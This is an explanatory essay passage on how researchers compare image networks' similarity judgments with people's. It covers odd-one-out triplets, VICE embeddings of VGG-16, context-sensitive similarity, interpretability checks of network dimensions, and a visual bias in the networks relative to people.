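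When simulated choices disagree with people's, the network may lack the relevant information, or it may have the information in a form that the chosen function gives little weight. The learned transformation shows what one could read out of the activations, but it cannot replace the plain comparison. It comes from the human data, so an embedding fitted to the transformed choices would partly describe people.

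### Choices without noise

The rule in step 4 selects the pair with the largest dot product, whatever the margin. In the example, the beetle and the bison score 7 and the next pair scores 2. If the abacus and the beetle had scored 6.9, the recorded choice would be the same. People facing such a close decision would split almost evenly, and a model fitted to their answers would learn that the two pairs are about equally similar.

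Some of this information can be recovered from many triplets. A pair that scores 6.9 will score higher than most of the pairs it is compared with in other triplets, and a pair that scores 2 will score lower than most, so VICE can learn that the first pair is more similar. But the overall scale can't be recovered, because multiplying all the activations by ten would multiply every dot product by a hundred and leave every choice the same.

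When people make the judgments, their disagreement determines the scale of the weights. In the earlier example of the dog, the lobster and the tomato, the model predicts that 71% of judges will pick the dog and 26% the tomato. If people answer in these proportions, doubling all the weights raises the average loss from 0.71 to 1.47, because the model then gives the dog far too high a probability. If a network always picks the dog, doubling the weights reduces the loss from 0.35 to 0.02, and larger weights reduce it further.

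Only two things stop the weights in the network's embedding from growing without limit. VICE's prior penalizes large weights, and 70 dimensions can't reproduce all the choices, so some predictions will be wrong, and a confident wrong prediction adds a great deal to the loss. The size of the weights therefore depends on the prior and on how well the embedding compresses the activations. It does not measure how decisive the network is, since the rule makes every choice fully decisive.

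A weight of 2 on a network dimension does not mean the same as a weight of 2 on a human one. This difference in scale does not affect correlations between human and network dimensions, but it does affect the predicted probabilities, which Mahner and colleagues use to calculate similarity matrices and to measure how much a dimension affects a choice.

An experimenter could instead turn the network's similarities into probabilities and draw random choices from them. Muttenthaler and colleagues computed such probabilities by multiplying the similarities by a constant before applying the softmax. In the example with scores of 7, 2 and 0, a constant of 1 gives the abacus a 99% chance of being the odd one out, and a constant of 0.1 gives it 48%. The constant therefore sets how noisy the network appears, and nothing in the network determines its value. They tried values between 1 and 0.00001 and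 found that calibration against human answers identified the best value most clearly. In a calibrated model, when the model gives its preferred answer a probability of 60%, people should give that answer 60% of the time. This would put the human and network weights on comparable scales, but the scale would come from the human answers.

### Similarity that changes with context

A fixed function gives each pair of photographs the same similarity whatever else is on the screen. Tversky's work and later studies suggest that people don't judge this way. *Context sensitivity improves human-machine visual alignment* (Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues, 2026) tested how much better a network's choices match people's when the similarity can change with the other photographs shown.

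The data came from an experiment by Brett Roads and Bradley Love in which people saw a query photograph surrounded by eight others and picked the two most similar to it. Born and colleagues turned each trial into six triplets. Each triplet contains the two photographs the person picked and one of the six left over, which counts as the odd one out. The query serves as the context, a fourth photograph outside the triplet.

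Their model first applies a learned transformation to the activations of the three photographs and scales them to the same length. It then computes the similarity of photographs *i* and *j* in context *c* as

similarity(*i*, *j*, given *c*) = *x*(*i*)ᵀ *A*(*c*) *x*(*j*)

Here *x*(*i*) is the list of transformed activations for photograph *i*, and *A*(*c*) is a matrix that the model calculates from the activations of the context photograph. If *A*(*c*) were the identity matrix, the formula would give the ordinary cosine. Otherwise, *A*(*c*) gives some directions more weight than others.

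One of their examples has a dog, a canoe and a horse-drawn cart. Suppose there are only two directions, one for animals and one for vehicles, and the dog has the values 1 and 0, the canoe 0 and 1, and the cart 0.6 and 0.8. The canoe and the cart then have a similarity of 0.8, and the dog and the cart 0.6, so the dog is the odd one out. If the context is a deer, the matrix might double the importance of the animal direction and halve that of the vehicle direction. The dog and the cart would then have a similarity of 1.2, and the canoe and the cart 0.4, so the canoe would be the odd one out. The person who saw these photographs with a deer chose the canoe as the odd one out, and so did the context-sensitive model.

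Born and colleagues tried this with three networks: DINOv2, trained on images alone; SigLIP, trained on images and text; and a classifier called ViT. They used each network in its original form and in a human-aligned version, which had been trained further to match human similarity judgments. Some of the team had helped develop the aligned versions in earlier work. The table shows what share of the choices in new trials each model predicted.

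| | No change | Learned fixed transformation | With context |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, original | 0.536 | 0.590 | 0.657 |
| DINOv2, human-aligned | 0.577 | 0.598 | 0.687 |
| SigLIP, original | 0.471 | 0.582 | 0.682 |
| SigLIP, human-aligned | 0.571 | 0.595 | 0.685 |
| ViT, original | 0.386 | 0.460 | 0.539 |
| ViT, human-aligned | 0.579 | 0.585 | 0.672 |

For the human-aligned DINOv2, accuracy rose from 0.577 to 0.687. Fitting a fixed transformation to the new task accounted for 0.021 of this gain, and the context accounted for 0.089. The context contributed a similar amount in all six versions, between 0.067 and 0.100.

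We shouldn't expect a gain this large in the ordinary odd-one-out task. The people in this experiment chose what was most like the query, so a model without the query lacked information that their choices depended on. Born and colleagues acknowledge that their triplets also assume that the two chosen photographs are more like each other than like the one left over, which people weren't asked to judge. A deer may resemble a dog for one reason and a cart for another, even if the dog and the cart are not alike. The THINGS experiment had no query, and VICE, which gives every pair a fixed score, already comes within a few percentage points of the noise ceiling there, so context can't improve predictions of random triplets much.

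The network's activations for the cart were the same with and without the deer, but comparing them differently reversed the choice. When a simulated choice differs from a person's, this may therefore be a failure of the fixed function that compares the activations, rather than of the network's activations themselves. Making the simulated choices depend on context would not be enough to fix the problem in an embedding, because VICE would still summarise those choices with one weight per photograph and dimension.

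### Scoring a photograph that was not in any triplet

VICE learns weights only for the photographs in its triplets, so it can't estimate how strongly a dimension such as "round" applies to a new photograph. But a network's activations for any new photograph are easy to compute, and a formula can convert them into dimension weights.

Mahner and colleagues fitted this formula with *ridge regression*. For each of the 70 dimensions, it predicts a photograph's weight as

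predicted weight = constant + *b*(1) × activation 1 + … + *b*(4,096) × activation 4,096

The regression chooses coefficients *b* that keep the squared errors small over the photographs whose weights VICE has already estimated, while penalizing the squares of the coefficients. Each dimension has 4,096 coefficients, and the network's units often respond to the same things, so without the penalty the regression could fit chance patterns in the sample with large positive and negative coefficients that nearly cancel out.

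The formula accounted for more than 75% of the variance in every dimension, and more than 85% in most. Each dimension is therefore close to a weighted sum of activations, generally spread over many units. The good fit is not very surprising, since the choices behind the dimensions came from these same activations. But VICE was fitted only to the choices, so it could have returned dimensions with no simple relation to the units. The unexplained variance may be due partly to the ReLU in VICE, which sets many weights to exactly zero, a value that a weighted sum rarely takes.

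Mahner and colleagues could change the colour of an object in a photograph and use this formula to calculate how its dimensions changed, without collecting new choices or refitting VICE. Because every step from the pixels to the predicted weight is differentiable, they could also calculate which parts of an image raise a dimension, and generate images that raise it as far as possible. But these results are about predicted weights, and the formula could be less accurate for edited or artificial images unlike any THINGS photograph than for the photographs used to fit it. Researchers could check this by simulating choices with the new images and refitting the embedding.

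The same regression can also predict human dimensions from a network's activations, as Contier and colleagues did with CLIP. That tests whether the network has the information a human dimension requires. Here, the regression predicts the network's own dimensions instead, so a good fit is not evidence about people.

### Whether the detour through choices is worth it

Because the network's activations are available in full, all 290 million similarities between pairs of the 24,102 photographs could be calculated directly. The procedure instead simulates choices on a sample of 20 million triplets, and records only which pair in each triplet is most similar.

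Researchers convert a network's activations into odd-one-out choices so that they can compare it with people, whose activations for 1,854 concepts can't be recorded in the same way. If they found human dimensions with VICE and network dimensions with, say, principal component analysis, any difference between them could come from the two methods. If they instead apply VICE to both sets of choices on the same task, its peculiarities affect both results. For example, VICE may merge two properties that usually occur together, but it will tend to do so for both people and the network.

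People were told to focus on the object, but VGG-16 processes the whole photograph, including the background, so Mahner and colleagues also tested whether this instruction mattered. For each of 300 random triplets, they collected 80 answers from people told to focus on the object and 80 from people told to focus on the entire image. After exclusions, 622 people remained. Agreement between the two groups was 0.872, practically the same as the maximum of 0.874 that the researchers estimated from the object group's own consistency. The wording of the instruction therefore probably doesn't explain differences between people and the network. Backgrounds may still affect people's judgments less than they affect the network's activations, whatever the instruction.

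The human and network data also differ in other ways. The human choices come from thousands of people who disagree, while the network's come from a single fixed rule. The human embedding covers one photograph per object, but Mahner and colleagues used 13 for the network to get more precise estimates. The number of dimensions the method finds depends on the amount of data and its noise, so the similar totals, 68 for people and 70 for the network, mean little. A stricter comparison would use the same photographs and triplets for both and add noise to the network's choices, but it would use less of what is known about the network.

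It is hard to tell from the 84.03% figure how much is lost by reducing similarities to choices, because the figure also reflects the reduction from 4,096 columns to 70. The factorization method that Mahner and colleagues introduced in 2026 avoids the first loss by working directly on the similarities, whether they come from activations or behaviour. Researchers must still decide how to measure similarity between two sets of activations.

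## What dimensions an image classifier uses

Many of the 70 dimensions that VICE found in VGG-16's simulated choices look much like the human ones. The photographs with the highest weights on a dimension may all show food, electronic devices or round things. Mahner and colleagues describe dimensions related to food, technology, fire and the home, and one for softness, which they count as something people know about an object. Other dimensions reflect appearance, such as white, green, transparent, round, boxy, tube-shaped or stringy. Some are mixtures, such as one for things that are both green and organic.

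The shape dimensions in the penultimate layer are perhaps the least expected, because image classifiers are known to rely more on texture and less on shape than people do. Mahner and colleagues suggest that networks do learn basic shapes, but that this may not be apparent from how they classify images. The two findings are compatible, because the final layer can give little weight to information that the penultimate layer contains.

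The researchers had 12 people name each dimension from a grid of 30 photographs. The top row had the photographs with the highest weights, and the rows below came from about 8%, 16%, 24% and 32% of the way down the ranking of 24,102 photographs. This let people see how the property faded as the weights fell, which can help them choose between labels such as "animal" and "furry". Each person gave up to five labels per dimension, and the published word clouds show the six most frequent. Computer crashes left three people's data incomplete.

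Mahner and colleagues named the human dimensions differently from the network's. They matched each human dimension to the SPoSE dimension that correlated with it most strongly and reused the labels people had already given that SPoSE dimension, using each set of labels only once. Because the two lists of names come from different procedures, comparing them would be a poor way to compare people with the network, so the researchers had the same raters look at both sets of dimensions.

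### Sorting the dimensions

Two experts from the laboratory looked at the photographs with the highest weights on each dimension, without being told whether the dimension came from people or from a network. They judged whether the dimension was mainly visual, mainly semantic, a mixture of the two, or unclear, and whether it reflected one concept, several concepts or nothing they could interpret. They agreed on 81.86% of the judgments about content and 90.00% of those about interpretability. A third rater settled the disagreements.

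These percentages include some agreement by chance. Suppose each rater called half of the dimensions semantic, a fifth visual, a fifth mixed and a tenth unclear. If they had assigned the labels at random in these proportions, they would still have agreed 34% of the time. Agreement of 82% would then be about 73% of the way from chance to perfect agreement, which is good but leaves room for doubt about individual dimensions. Chance could explain more of the 90% agreement on interpretability. If both raters thought 85% of the dimensions reflected a single concept, they would agree at least 72% of the time by chance.

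The distinction seems harder for people outside the laboratory. In their later study of 162 vision models, Mahner and colleagues asked crowd workers to make a similar four-way choice, and the typical worker agreed with the majority on 67% of the dimensions.

The blinding may also have been imperfect. The laboratory had worked with the human dimensions for years, so an expert might have recognised the photographs from a dimension such as "bathroom-related". Recognising them wouldn't necessarily change the expert's answers, but the blinding would be more reassuring if the raters had never seen either set.

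### The visual bias

The raters judged most of the human dimensions to be semantic and only a few to be mixed. VGG-16 had a larger proportion of visual and mixed dimensions. Mahner and colleagues call this difference a *visual bias*.

In *Does AI perceive and make sense of the world the same way* (2025), a press statement about the study from the Max Planck Institute for Human Cognitive and Brain Sciences, Mahner says that people focus mainly on what an object is and what they know about it, whereas AI models rely more on properties such as shape and colour. The evidence comes from five image networks, a narrower group than the term "AI models" suggests.

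A similar share of dimensions was unclear to the raters in both embeddings, 7.35% for people (5 of 68) and 8.57% for VGG-16 (6 of 70). To account for how strong each dimension is, we can also compare their share of the embedding's total weight, which is 3.83% for people and 8.02% for VGG-16. By this measure, the network relies about twice as much on unclear dimensions, although they are a small part of either embedding.

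"Semantic" cannot mean quite the same thing for VGG-16 as for a person, because VGG-16 processes a new photograph using only its pixels. It has to compute "food-related" from appearance, just as it computes "green". A rater who calls a network dimension semantic means that the photographs with high weights share a kind or a use even though they look different. The label describes the result of the network's computation and doesn't show that the network encodes the fact that people eat food.

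Some properties are also hard to classify as either semantic or visual. Softness counts as semantic because it is something people know about an object, but they can often see it in the folds of a blanket or the texture of fur. Fire is a kind of thing, but it is also bright and orange. The label "mixed" is meant for such cases, but reasonable people could disagree about when to use it. Their disagreement could affect the size of the bias, because Mahner and colleagues base it on mixed dimensions as well as purely visual ones.

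### Other networks and earlier layers

VGG-16 is an old network, and its dimensions might be peculiar to it. Mahner and colleagues therefore gave the raters dimensions from four others:

- ResNet-50 and DenseNet, which are also image classifiers but connect their layers differently
- Barlow Twins, which learns without category labels by making its features agree for two altered copies of the same photograph
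- CLIP, which learns to match images with their captions

All four networks had a larger proportion of visual and mixed dimensions than people did, so the bias does not depend on VGG-16's particular design. It doesn't depend on training with category labels either, since Barlow Twins was trained without labels and CLIP was trained on captions.

CLIP's bias was smaller. Captions often describe what an object is for or where it belongs, so learning from them could lead a network to group objects that look different. But CLIP also learned from a much larger and more varied collection of images than the ImageNet classifiers did. Mahner and colleagues mention both as possible reasons, and comparing CLIP with VGG-16 cannot separate their effects. That would require training two networks of the same design on the same images, one with captions and one without.

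Repeating the result in five networks also can't rule out a cause in the procedure, because the same procedure would affect all five. One possible cause is that the human embedding has one photograph of each object and the VGG-16 embedding has 13. If a network dimension has high weights for red cars and low weights for blue ones, it is clearly about colour. With only one photograph of a car, a rater can't make that comparison and may be more likely to describe a dimension by the kinds of objects in it. This could make the human dimensions look somewhat more semantic than they are. This explanation would be easy to test by fitting the network's embedding to the same 1,854 photographs that people saw and having new raters sort the resulting dimensions.

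Within VGG-16, the bias was stronger in the convolutional layers than in the penultimate layer. This is to be expected, because a classifier's early layers respond to simple features such as edges and colours, and its later layers combine them into something closer to categories. But part of the difference probably comes from averaging each convolutional feature over the whole image. In VGG-16's first block, this leaves 64 numbers for each photograph, which might measure how much green or how many vertical edges it contains but not how these are arranged. An embedding fitted to such averages would almost have to be visual. Averaging explains the difference less convincingly for the late convolutional layer, where a single feature may already respond to something as complex as a wheel or an eye.

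Even the penultimate layer kept a clear bias, although the next step is to name the object. To classify a photograph correctly, VGG-16 only has to make the 1,000 categories separable, and nothing in its training requires a banana to be closer to a loaf of bread than to a yellow taxi. Ordinary training on ImageNet uses no information about how the categories are related, so mistaking a banana for a taxi is penalised as much as mistaking it for bread. People have many reasons unrelated to recognition for treating a banana and a loaf of bread as alike.

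### Whether the human comparison is the right one

Mahner and colleagues acknowledge that the visual bias might come from comparing a network's fast recognition with people's slower reflection. VGG-16 may be a model of *core object recognition*, the rapid process by which the visual system identifies an object, and this process may rely mainly on appearance in people too. In the odd-one-out task, people also have time to think about what the objects are for.

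The MEG recordings make this plausible, because the signals for "white" peaked well before those for "food-related", and people took much longer still to make an odd-one-out choice. Mahner and colleagues reply that even if human recognition turns out to be mainly visual, their results would still show that the networks are limited as models of the mental representations behind similarity judgments. This is a narrower claim than that the networks process objects in the wrong way.

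*Feature-based principles of category selectivity in human visual cortex* ranked categories by how selectively the human inferotemporal cortex responds to them, did the same for the high-level layers of neural networks, and found only moderate agreement between the rankings. It then used dimensions derived from human behaviour to predict how selective the response to each category would be. A small set of mainly semantic dimensions explained the brain's rankings, while explaining the networks' rankings required a larger set of mostly visual ones.

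If this holds up, slow reflection does not fully explain the difference between people and networks, since the difference also appears when one compares the networks with a visual area of the brain. The method also avoids the need to interpret a network's own dimensions, because it describes both systems with the same human ones. But dimensions derived from people may describe networks less well, which could partly explain why describing the networks took more of them.

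### A check with text vectors

The evidence for the visual bias depends on two experts' judgments of photographs, so Mahner and colleagues looked for a way to check it without raters. They used vectors derived only from text, which should contain more information about a dimension such as "food-related" than about one such as "round". If the experts classified the dimensions well, the vectors should help distinguish the dimensions the experts called semantic from those they called visual.

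For the human dimensions, this worked with a *balanced accuracy* of up to 90%, well above what guessing would achieve. That was the best result, and other versions of the check did less well. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies within each class, and it is the right measure here because most of the human dimensions are semantic. If there were 50 semantic dimensions and 10 visual ones, calling all of them semantic would be correct for 83% of them, but the balanced accuracy would be only 50%, the average of 100% for the semantic dimensions and 0% for the visual ones.

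Mahner and colleagues report a similar pattern of visual bias with the text vectors and conclude that the bias is not solely a product of their raters' opinions. The balanced accuracy supports only the narrower claim that the raters' distinction between semantic and visual corresponds to a measurable difference between dimensions. It doesn't measure the size of the bias, because it weights each class equally regardless of how many dimensions the class contains. The score could be 90% whether an embedding had 10 visual dimensions or 40. The best score also comes from the human dimensions, but the size of the bias depends just as much on whether the raters sorted the network's dimensions correctly.

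Text also contains visual information, such as that tomatoes are red and balls are round, so a visual dimension that follows the usual colours of things would be partly predictable from text. Text vectors might not distinguish a dimension for green things from one for plants. In such cases, raters could choose the wrong label, and that label could still be consistent with the text vectors.

### Which part of the photograph matters

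A dimension's label can be wrong even if everybody who sees the photographs with the highest weights agrees on it. Photographs of fruit may all have high weights on a dimension because they show fruit, because they show round things or because the photographers used white backgrounds. Mahner and colleagues used three methods to find out what the network was responding to. All three use the regression formula that predicts dimension weights from activations.

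One method was *Grad-CAM*, which produces a heat map of the image regions that contribute most to a network's output. Researchers normally use it to explain a classification, such as "dog" instead of "cat". Mahner and colleagues used it to explain an image's predicted weight on a dimension.

In its standard form, Grad-CAM starts from a convolutional layer, where each feature has an activation at every position in the image. For each feature, it calculates how much the output would change if the activation at each position rose slightly, and averages this over all positions. It then multiplies the feature's activations by this average, adds up the results across features at each position, and sets negative totals to zero.

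For example, suppose that an image has only a left half and a right half, and that the layer has two features:

| | Multiplier | Left half | Right half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation of feature A | 0.5 | 4 | 1 |
| Activation of feature B | −0.2 | 0 | 3 |
| Total | | 2.0 | −0.1 |
| Heat map | | 2.0 | 0 |

The heat map highlights only the left half. The right half also has some of feature A, which raises the predicted weight there, but feature B lowers it by slightly more.

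Mahner and colleagues published heat maps of several dimensions for each of three photographs, including ones of a torch and a wineglass. Different dimensions highlighted different parts of the same photograph, and the highlighted parts fitted the dimensions' labels. The penultimate layer's dimensions can thus be traced back to particular parts of an image, even though the layer no longer has separate activations for each position.

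Heat maps are good at showing when a dimension depends on the wrong part of the picture. If the map for "animal-related" covered the grass and left out the cow, the label would be doubtful. Heat maps are less useful for choosing between properties of the same region. A map that highlights the bowl of a wineglass would be equally consistent with "transparent", "round" and "used for drinking". The published maps also cover only three photographs, so they illustrate the method more than they test the 70 dimensions.

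### Images made to raise a dimension

The researchers also generated new images with the highest possible weights on a dimension. They hoped these images would exaggerate the properties the dimension responds to, since an ordinary photograph has many properties at once.

They used StyleGAN-XL, a network that turns a list of random numbers into a realistic image. For each dimension, the procedure had two stages. They first generated images from 100,000 random lists, predicted the weights of each image on all 70 dimensions and kept the images with the highest weights on the chosen one. They then changed the random numbers behind those images in small steps to minimise

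loss = −α × (predicted weight on the chosen dimension) − β × log *p*

Here *p* is the chosen dimension's probability after the predicted weights on all dimensions are converted into probabilities, and α and β set the importance of each term. The first term favors images with a high weight on the chosen dimension, and the second favors images with a higher weight on that dimension than on the others.

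Without the second term, the procedure might find an image that raises many dimensions together. Suppose that there are only two dimensions, "round" and "white", that α and β are both 1, and that we want an image for "round".

| | Weight on "round" | Weight on "white" | *p* for "round" | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image of a white plate | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0.50 | −2.31 |
| Image of a dark wheel | 2.5 | 0 | 0.92 | −2.42 |

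The plate has a higher weight on "round", but the wheel has a lower loss because its weight on "white" is zero. The procedure would therefore select the wheel, which is more useful for telling whether the dimension represents shape or colour.

Mahner and colleagues placed ten generated images next to the ten THINGS photographs with the highest weights on the same dimension. The generated images had high predicted weights, and the properties they emphasised seemed to match the labels people had given the dimension. This makes it less likely that a label describes a coincidental feature of the THINGS photographs. For example, if a dimension labelled "fruit" responded to white backgrounds that the fruit photographs happened to share, the generated images could have shown white backgrounds without any fruit.

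The test is still lenient in two ways. StyleGAN-XL produces realistic images of the kinds of things it has learned, so its images tend to look like recognisable objects even if the dimension responds to a pattern that nobody would call an object. People also judged whether the generated images matched the labels, and it is easy to see roundness in a picture after reading the word "round". A stricter test would show the generated images to people who don't know the labels and ask them which dimension each set came from.

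Images made to maximise a dimension also show only what it responds to most strongly. If a dimension responded most strongly to animals and somewhat less to wire mesh, every such image could be an animal, and the label "animal-related" would look right despite the response to wire mesh.

### Changing one property at a time

Properties that researchers want to separate often occur together in photographs. Limes are green and organic, and most green things in a collection of photographs may be organic too. Mahner and colleagues therefore edited photographs to change one property and used the formula to predict how the dimensions would change. In their examples, they changed an object's colour, shape or background.

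Editing a property of a photograph raised or lowered the predicted weights on the dimensions that seemed to represent that property, largely as the researchers expected. This is stronger evidence than the heat maps or the generated images because the researchers could predict which dimension should change. The rest of the photograph also stayed the same, so the change in the weight had to come from the edit.

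A single edit does not fully settle what a dimension represents, especially if the dimension is mixed. If turning a lime purple lowers its weight on "green and organic", colour matters, but the edit does not show whether being a fruit matters too. One could test this by comparing images of a green lime, a purple lime, a green car and a purple car. Only the green lime will have a high weight if the dimension requires both properties, but the green car will have one too if the dimension is just about greenness. The formula's predictions may also be less reliable for a purple lime than for an ordinary one.

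All three methods made the dimensions look coherent. In a statement from the Max Planck Institute for Human Cognitive and Brain Sciences, Mahner calls the methods strict tests and says they all indicated "very interpretable dimensions". But none of them involves a systematic search for photographs that wrongly have or lack a high weight on a dimension. Mahner and colleagues found such photographs only when they compared the network's dimensions directly with their closest human counterparts.

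## Where human and network dimensions agree and differ

Mahner and colleagues used their two embeddings to compute one similarity matrix for people and one for VGG-16. The matrices correlated at 0.55, so the network's similarities account for about 30% of the variance in the human ones (0.55² ≈ 0.30). Noise in the human matrix can explain only a little of the remaining variance, because for the 48 objects with complete data, similarities from the human embedding captured 82.85% of the variance in those measured directly, a correlation of about 0.91.

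VGG-16 did not do badly on this measure compared with ResNet-50, DenseNet, Barlow Twins and CLIP.

A correlation of 0.55 could mean that the network has a few of the human dimensions exactly and lacks the rest, or that it has rough versions of nearly all of them. Comparing individual dimensions can distinguish these cases.

### Matching the dimensions

Mahner and colleagues matched each human dimension to the network dimension whose weights correlated with it most strongly across the objects. They did this both with and without letting several human dimensions share a match.

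Suppose the network has a single dimension for green, organic things, which correlates at 0.7 with the human dimension for plants and at 0.6 with the one for green. If the same network dimension can be matched to several human dimensions, both of these have a good match. If it can be used only once, the human dimension for green must be matched to one of the remaining network dimensions, which might correlate with it at only 0.2. A large drop in correlation when reuse isn't allowed suggests that the network merges properties that people separate.

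Correlations reached 0.80 for only a few dimensions and declined gradually from there. With 1,854 objects, the best match among 70 unrelated dimensions would typically correlate at only about 0.06, or somewhat more if a few objects have very large weights. Chance therefore can't explain the good matches, but it could account for part of the weakest ones. In their later study of 162 vision models, Mahner and colleagues corrected for chance by shuffling the photographs and measuring how well the dimensions still matched.

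They then tested whether the few good matches were enough to produce the overall correlation of 0.55. They ranked the network dimensions by how well they matched a human one, computed a similarity matrix from the first dimension alone, and correlated it with the human matrix. They then added the other dimensions one at a time, recalculating the correlation after each. All 70 dimensions together explain about 30% of the variance in the human matrix, and it took the first 40 to reach 95% of that amount, or about 29% of the variance.

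So the overall score depends on more than a handful of good matches. But fewer than 40 dimensions might be enough to reach 95% if the most useful one were chosen at each step. A network dimension can match a human one closely and still contribute little to the similarity matrix, for instance because few objects have the property.

### Photographs on which matched dimensions disagree

A network dimension can correlate at 0.80 with a human dimension and still differ from it on many photographs. For example, suppose 100 of 1,000 photographs show animals, and the human dimension has a weight of 1 for every animal and 0 for everything else. A network dimension would correlate with it at 0.80 if it had a weight of 1 for 82 of the animals and 18 photographs of other things, and 0 for the rest.

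| | Network weight 1 | Network weight 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Animal | 82 | 18 |
| Not an animal | 18 | 882 |

These two dimensions have a high correlation (0.80), mainly because both are zero for most of the photographs. Nearly a fifth of the photographs with a high weight show no animal, and nearly one in five animals is missing from that group.

To find where human and network dimensions disagree, Mahner and colleagues took closely matched pairs and compared each image's weight on the human dimension with its weight on the network dimension. Images with high weights on both looked as the dimensions' labels suggested. The researchers then searched for images with a high human weight and a low network weight, and for the reverse.

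In one such pair, the human dimension had consistently high weights for animals, including some with very low weights on the network dimension. The network dimension also had high weights for non-animals such as natural objects, cages and mesh. In another pair, the human dimension covered string-like things, while the network dimension also included objects that are not string-like. Mahner and colleagues suggest that this network dimension may respond to thin, curved objects in general, or to some specific property of the images.

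VGG-16's "animal-related" dimension may respond to cages because the network's training photographs included many animals behind wire, or because the layer responds to a fine, repeated texture that fur, scales and mesh have in common. Removing the wire from photographs of caged animals would test the first explanation, and changing the texture of the animals' coats would test the second. In either case, "animal-related" would be the wrong name for what the dimension measures, even though it describes the highest-scoring photographs well.

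The network's dimensions had looked coherent in the heat maps, the generated images and the edited photographs. These disagreements did not show up there because those methods mostly test what a dimension responds to strongly.

A method that starts from high network weights can't find the animals with low ones. Finding them requires a list of animals from outside the network, which the human dimension provides. A dictionary could also supply a list of animals, but there is no standard list of string-like things. Human weights are also graded, so they show that an object is strongly string-like, not merely that the word could apply.

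Mahner and colleagues treat the disagreements as evidence of the limits of such visualisation techniques and conclude that the network's dimensions only approximate the human ones. The published examples come from three closely matched pairs, so they do not show how common such mistakes are across all 70 dimensions. However, pairs with lower correlations must share less variance.

### Which dimension drives a choice

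A dimension can differ between people and the network without affecting many choices. To find out which dimensions matter, Mahner and colleagues used a *jackknife*, a procedure that leaves out one part of a model at a time. For each triplet, they calculated the probabilities of the three choices from the complete embedding, then recalculated them with one dimension removed. The change in the probabilities measures that dimension's relevance to the choice.

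In the earlier example, the model gave the dog a 71% chance of being the odd one out among a dog, a lobster and a tomato. Removing one dimension at a time gives these probabilities:

| Dimension removed | Dog is odd | Tomato is odd | Lobster is odd | Change for the dog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.71 | 0.26 | 0.04 | |
| Red | 0.35 | 0.57 | 0.08 | −0.36 |
| Food | 0.35 | 0.57 | 0.08 | −0.36 |
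| Animal | 0.91 | 0.05 | 0.05 | +0.20 |

Removing "red" lowers the score for the lobster and the tomato from 3 to 1.5, while the score for the dog and the lobster stays at 2, so the most probable choice changes from the dog to the tomato. Removing "animal" instead leaves the dog with nothing in common with the lobster, and the dog's probability of being the odd one out rises to 0.91. So "red" and "food" support choosing the dog, and "animal" counts against it.

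The two dimensions also tie in this example, because the lobster and the tomato are equally alike in colour and in being food. Removing both dimensions lowers the dog's probability by 0.60, less than the sum of their separate effects, 0.71. When properties overlap like this, a choice may have no single reason, even though the jackknife usually ranks one dimension slightly higher.

Mahner and colleagues applied the procedure to 10 million random triplets. For each triplet, they identified the most relevant dimension and recorded whether raters had called it semantic, visual, mixed or unclear. The most relevant dimension was usually semantic in the human embedding, while visual and mixed dimensions were more relevant for VGG-16. This difference was larger than in the ratings of the dimensions themselves, and they conclude that behaviour amplifies the difference between people and the network.

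Some of this amplification may come from counting only the most influential dimension in each triplet. If the strongest semantic dimension changed the probability by 0.3 in every triplet and the strongest visual one changed it by 0.2, the count would be 100% semantic, even though visual dimensions had two thirds as much influence. Adding up the changes for all the dimensions in each triplet would better show how much each type contributes. The published triplets also include human choices for which visual dimensions mattered.

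People and the network often agreed in both their choices and the dimensions behind them. But in a sizable fraction of cases, according to Mahner and colleagues, they made the same choice based on strongly different representations.

A person and a network can make the same odd-one-out choice for different reasons. In an invented example, both pick the dog from a dog, a lobster and a tomato, the person because the other two are food and the network because the other two are red. If a yellow banana replaces the tomato, the person's reason for picking the dog still applies, but the network's does not. A measure that counts only matching choices would record full agreement on the first triplet and would not show that the person and the network might disagree on the second.

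The jackknife removes dimensions from the embeddings, not from the network itself, so it explains the choices that the embedding predicts. These may differ from the network's own choices, because VGG-16's embedding does not reproduce all of the network's similarities. One could check the result by removing the pattern that corresponds to a dimension from the penultimate layer's activations and recomputing the choices, but no comparable test is possible for people.

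### Human dimensions that networks miss

An earlier study, *Human alignment of neural network representations* (Muttenthaler et al., 2023), sorted the THINGS triplets by the human dimension that seemed to explain each choice, then measured how well dozens of networks did on each group. The networks it tested are now old, but it remains the broadest test of which human dimensions the networks of that period had learned.

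They first discarded every triplet for which VICE predicted the wrong choice. This removed most of the disagreement between people, so a perfect network could score 100% on the remaining triplets instead of about 67%. For each remaining triplet, they then added the weights of the two grouped objects on each of 45 VICE dimensions and assigned the triplet to the dimension with the largest sum. For a dog and a lobster with the weights used above, the sums are 3 for "animal", 1 for "food" and 1 for "red", so the triplet belongs to "animal".

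Using sums is a little crude, because a pair like dog and tomato would also belong to "animal", with a sum of 2, although the tomato isn't an animal and the dimension adds nothing to their similarity. Discarding the wrongly predicted triplets removes most such cases, because VICE rarely predicts that people will group two things with nothing in common. The jackknife avoids the problem by measuring a dimension's effect on the choice.

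Muttenthaler and colleagues found that networks represented food and animals well but did poorly on sports-related and royal objects, especially if trained only on ImageNet. For one animal dimension, the ImageNet networks did worst and those trained on images and text did well. But for vehicles, some ImageNet classifiers did best when the researchers used the activations unchanged, and the image-text networks were among the worst.

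Ridge regression was also used to predict each VICE dimension from the networks' activations. For most networks, it explained more than 70% of the variance in the dimensions that matter most for human choices, and less in the minor ones. Sports and royalty are minor dimensions, which may partly explain why networks seem to lack them. If few objects have a property, the regression has few examples to learn it from.

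The success with animals is compatible with VGG-16's imperfect animal dimension. In a random triplet with two animals and a hammer, a rough animal dimension is enough for a network to make the same choice as people, and its other dimensions may help. The cages and the missing animals will affect relatively few triplets.

Muttenthaler and colleagues also asked why some networks agree with people more than others. Accuracy on ImageNet hardly predicted agreement with people's choices (correlation 0.10). Two sets of networks show what did matter: 11 versions of ResNet-50 with different training objectives or related settings, and 16 networks with different designs but the same objective.

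| What varied | Accuracy on ImageNet | Agreement with people's choices |
|---|---|---|
| Objective and related settings | 76.9–78.2% | 41.0–52.8% |
| Network design | 71.7–80.8% | 50.4–51.7% |

The versions of ResNet-50 were almost equally good at classification but differed by nearly 12 percentage points in their agreement with people. Agreement hardly differed among the 16 designs, even though their classification performance varied much more. The number of parameters had no consistent effect on agreement either.

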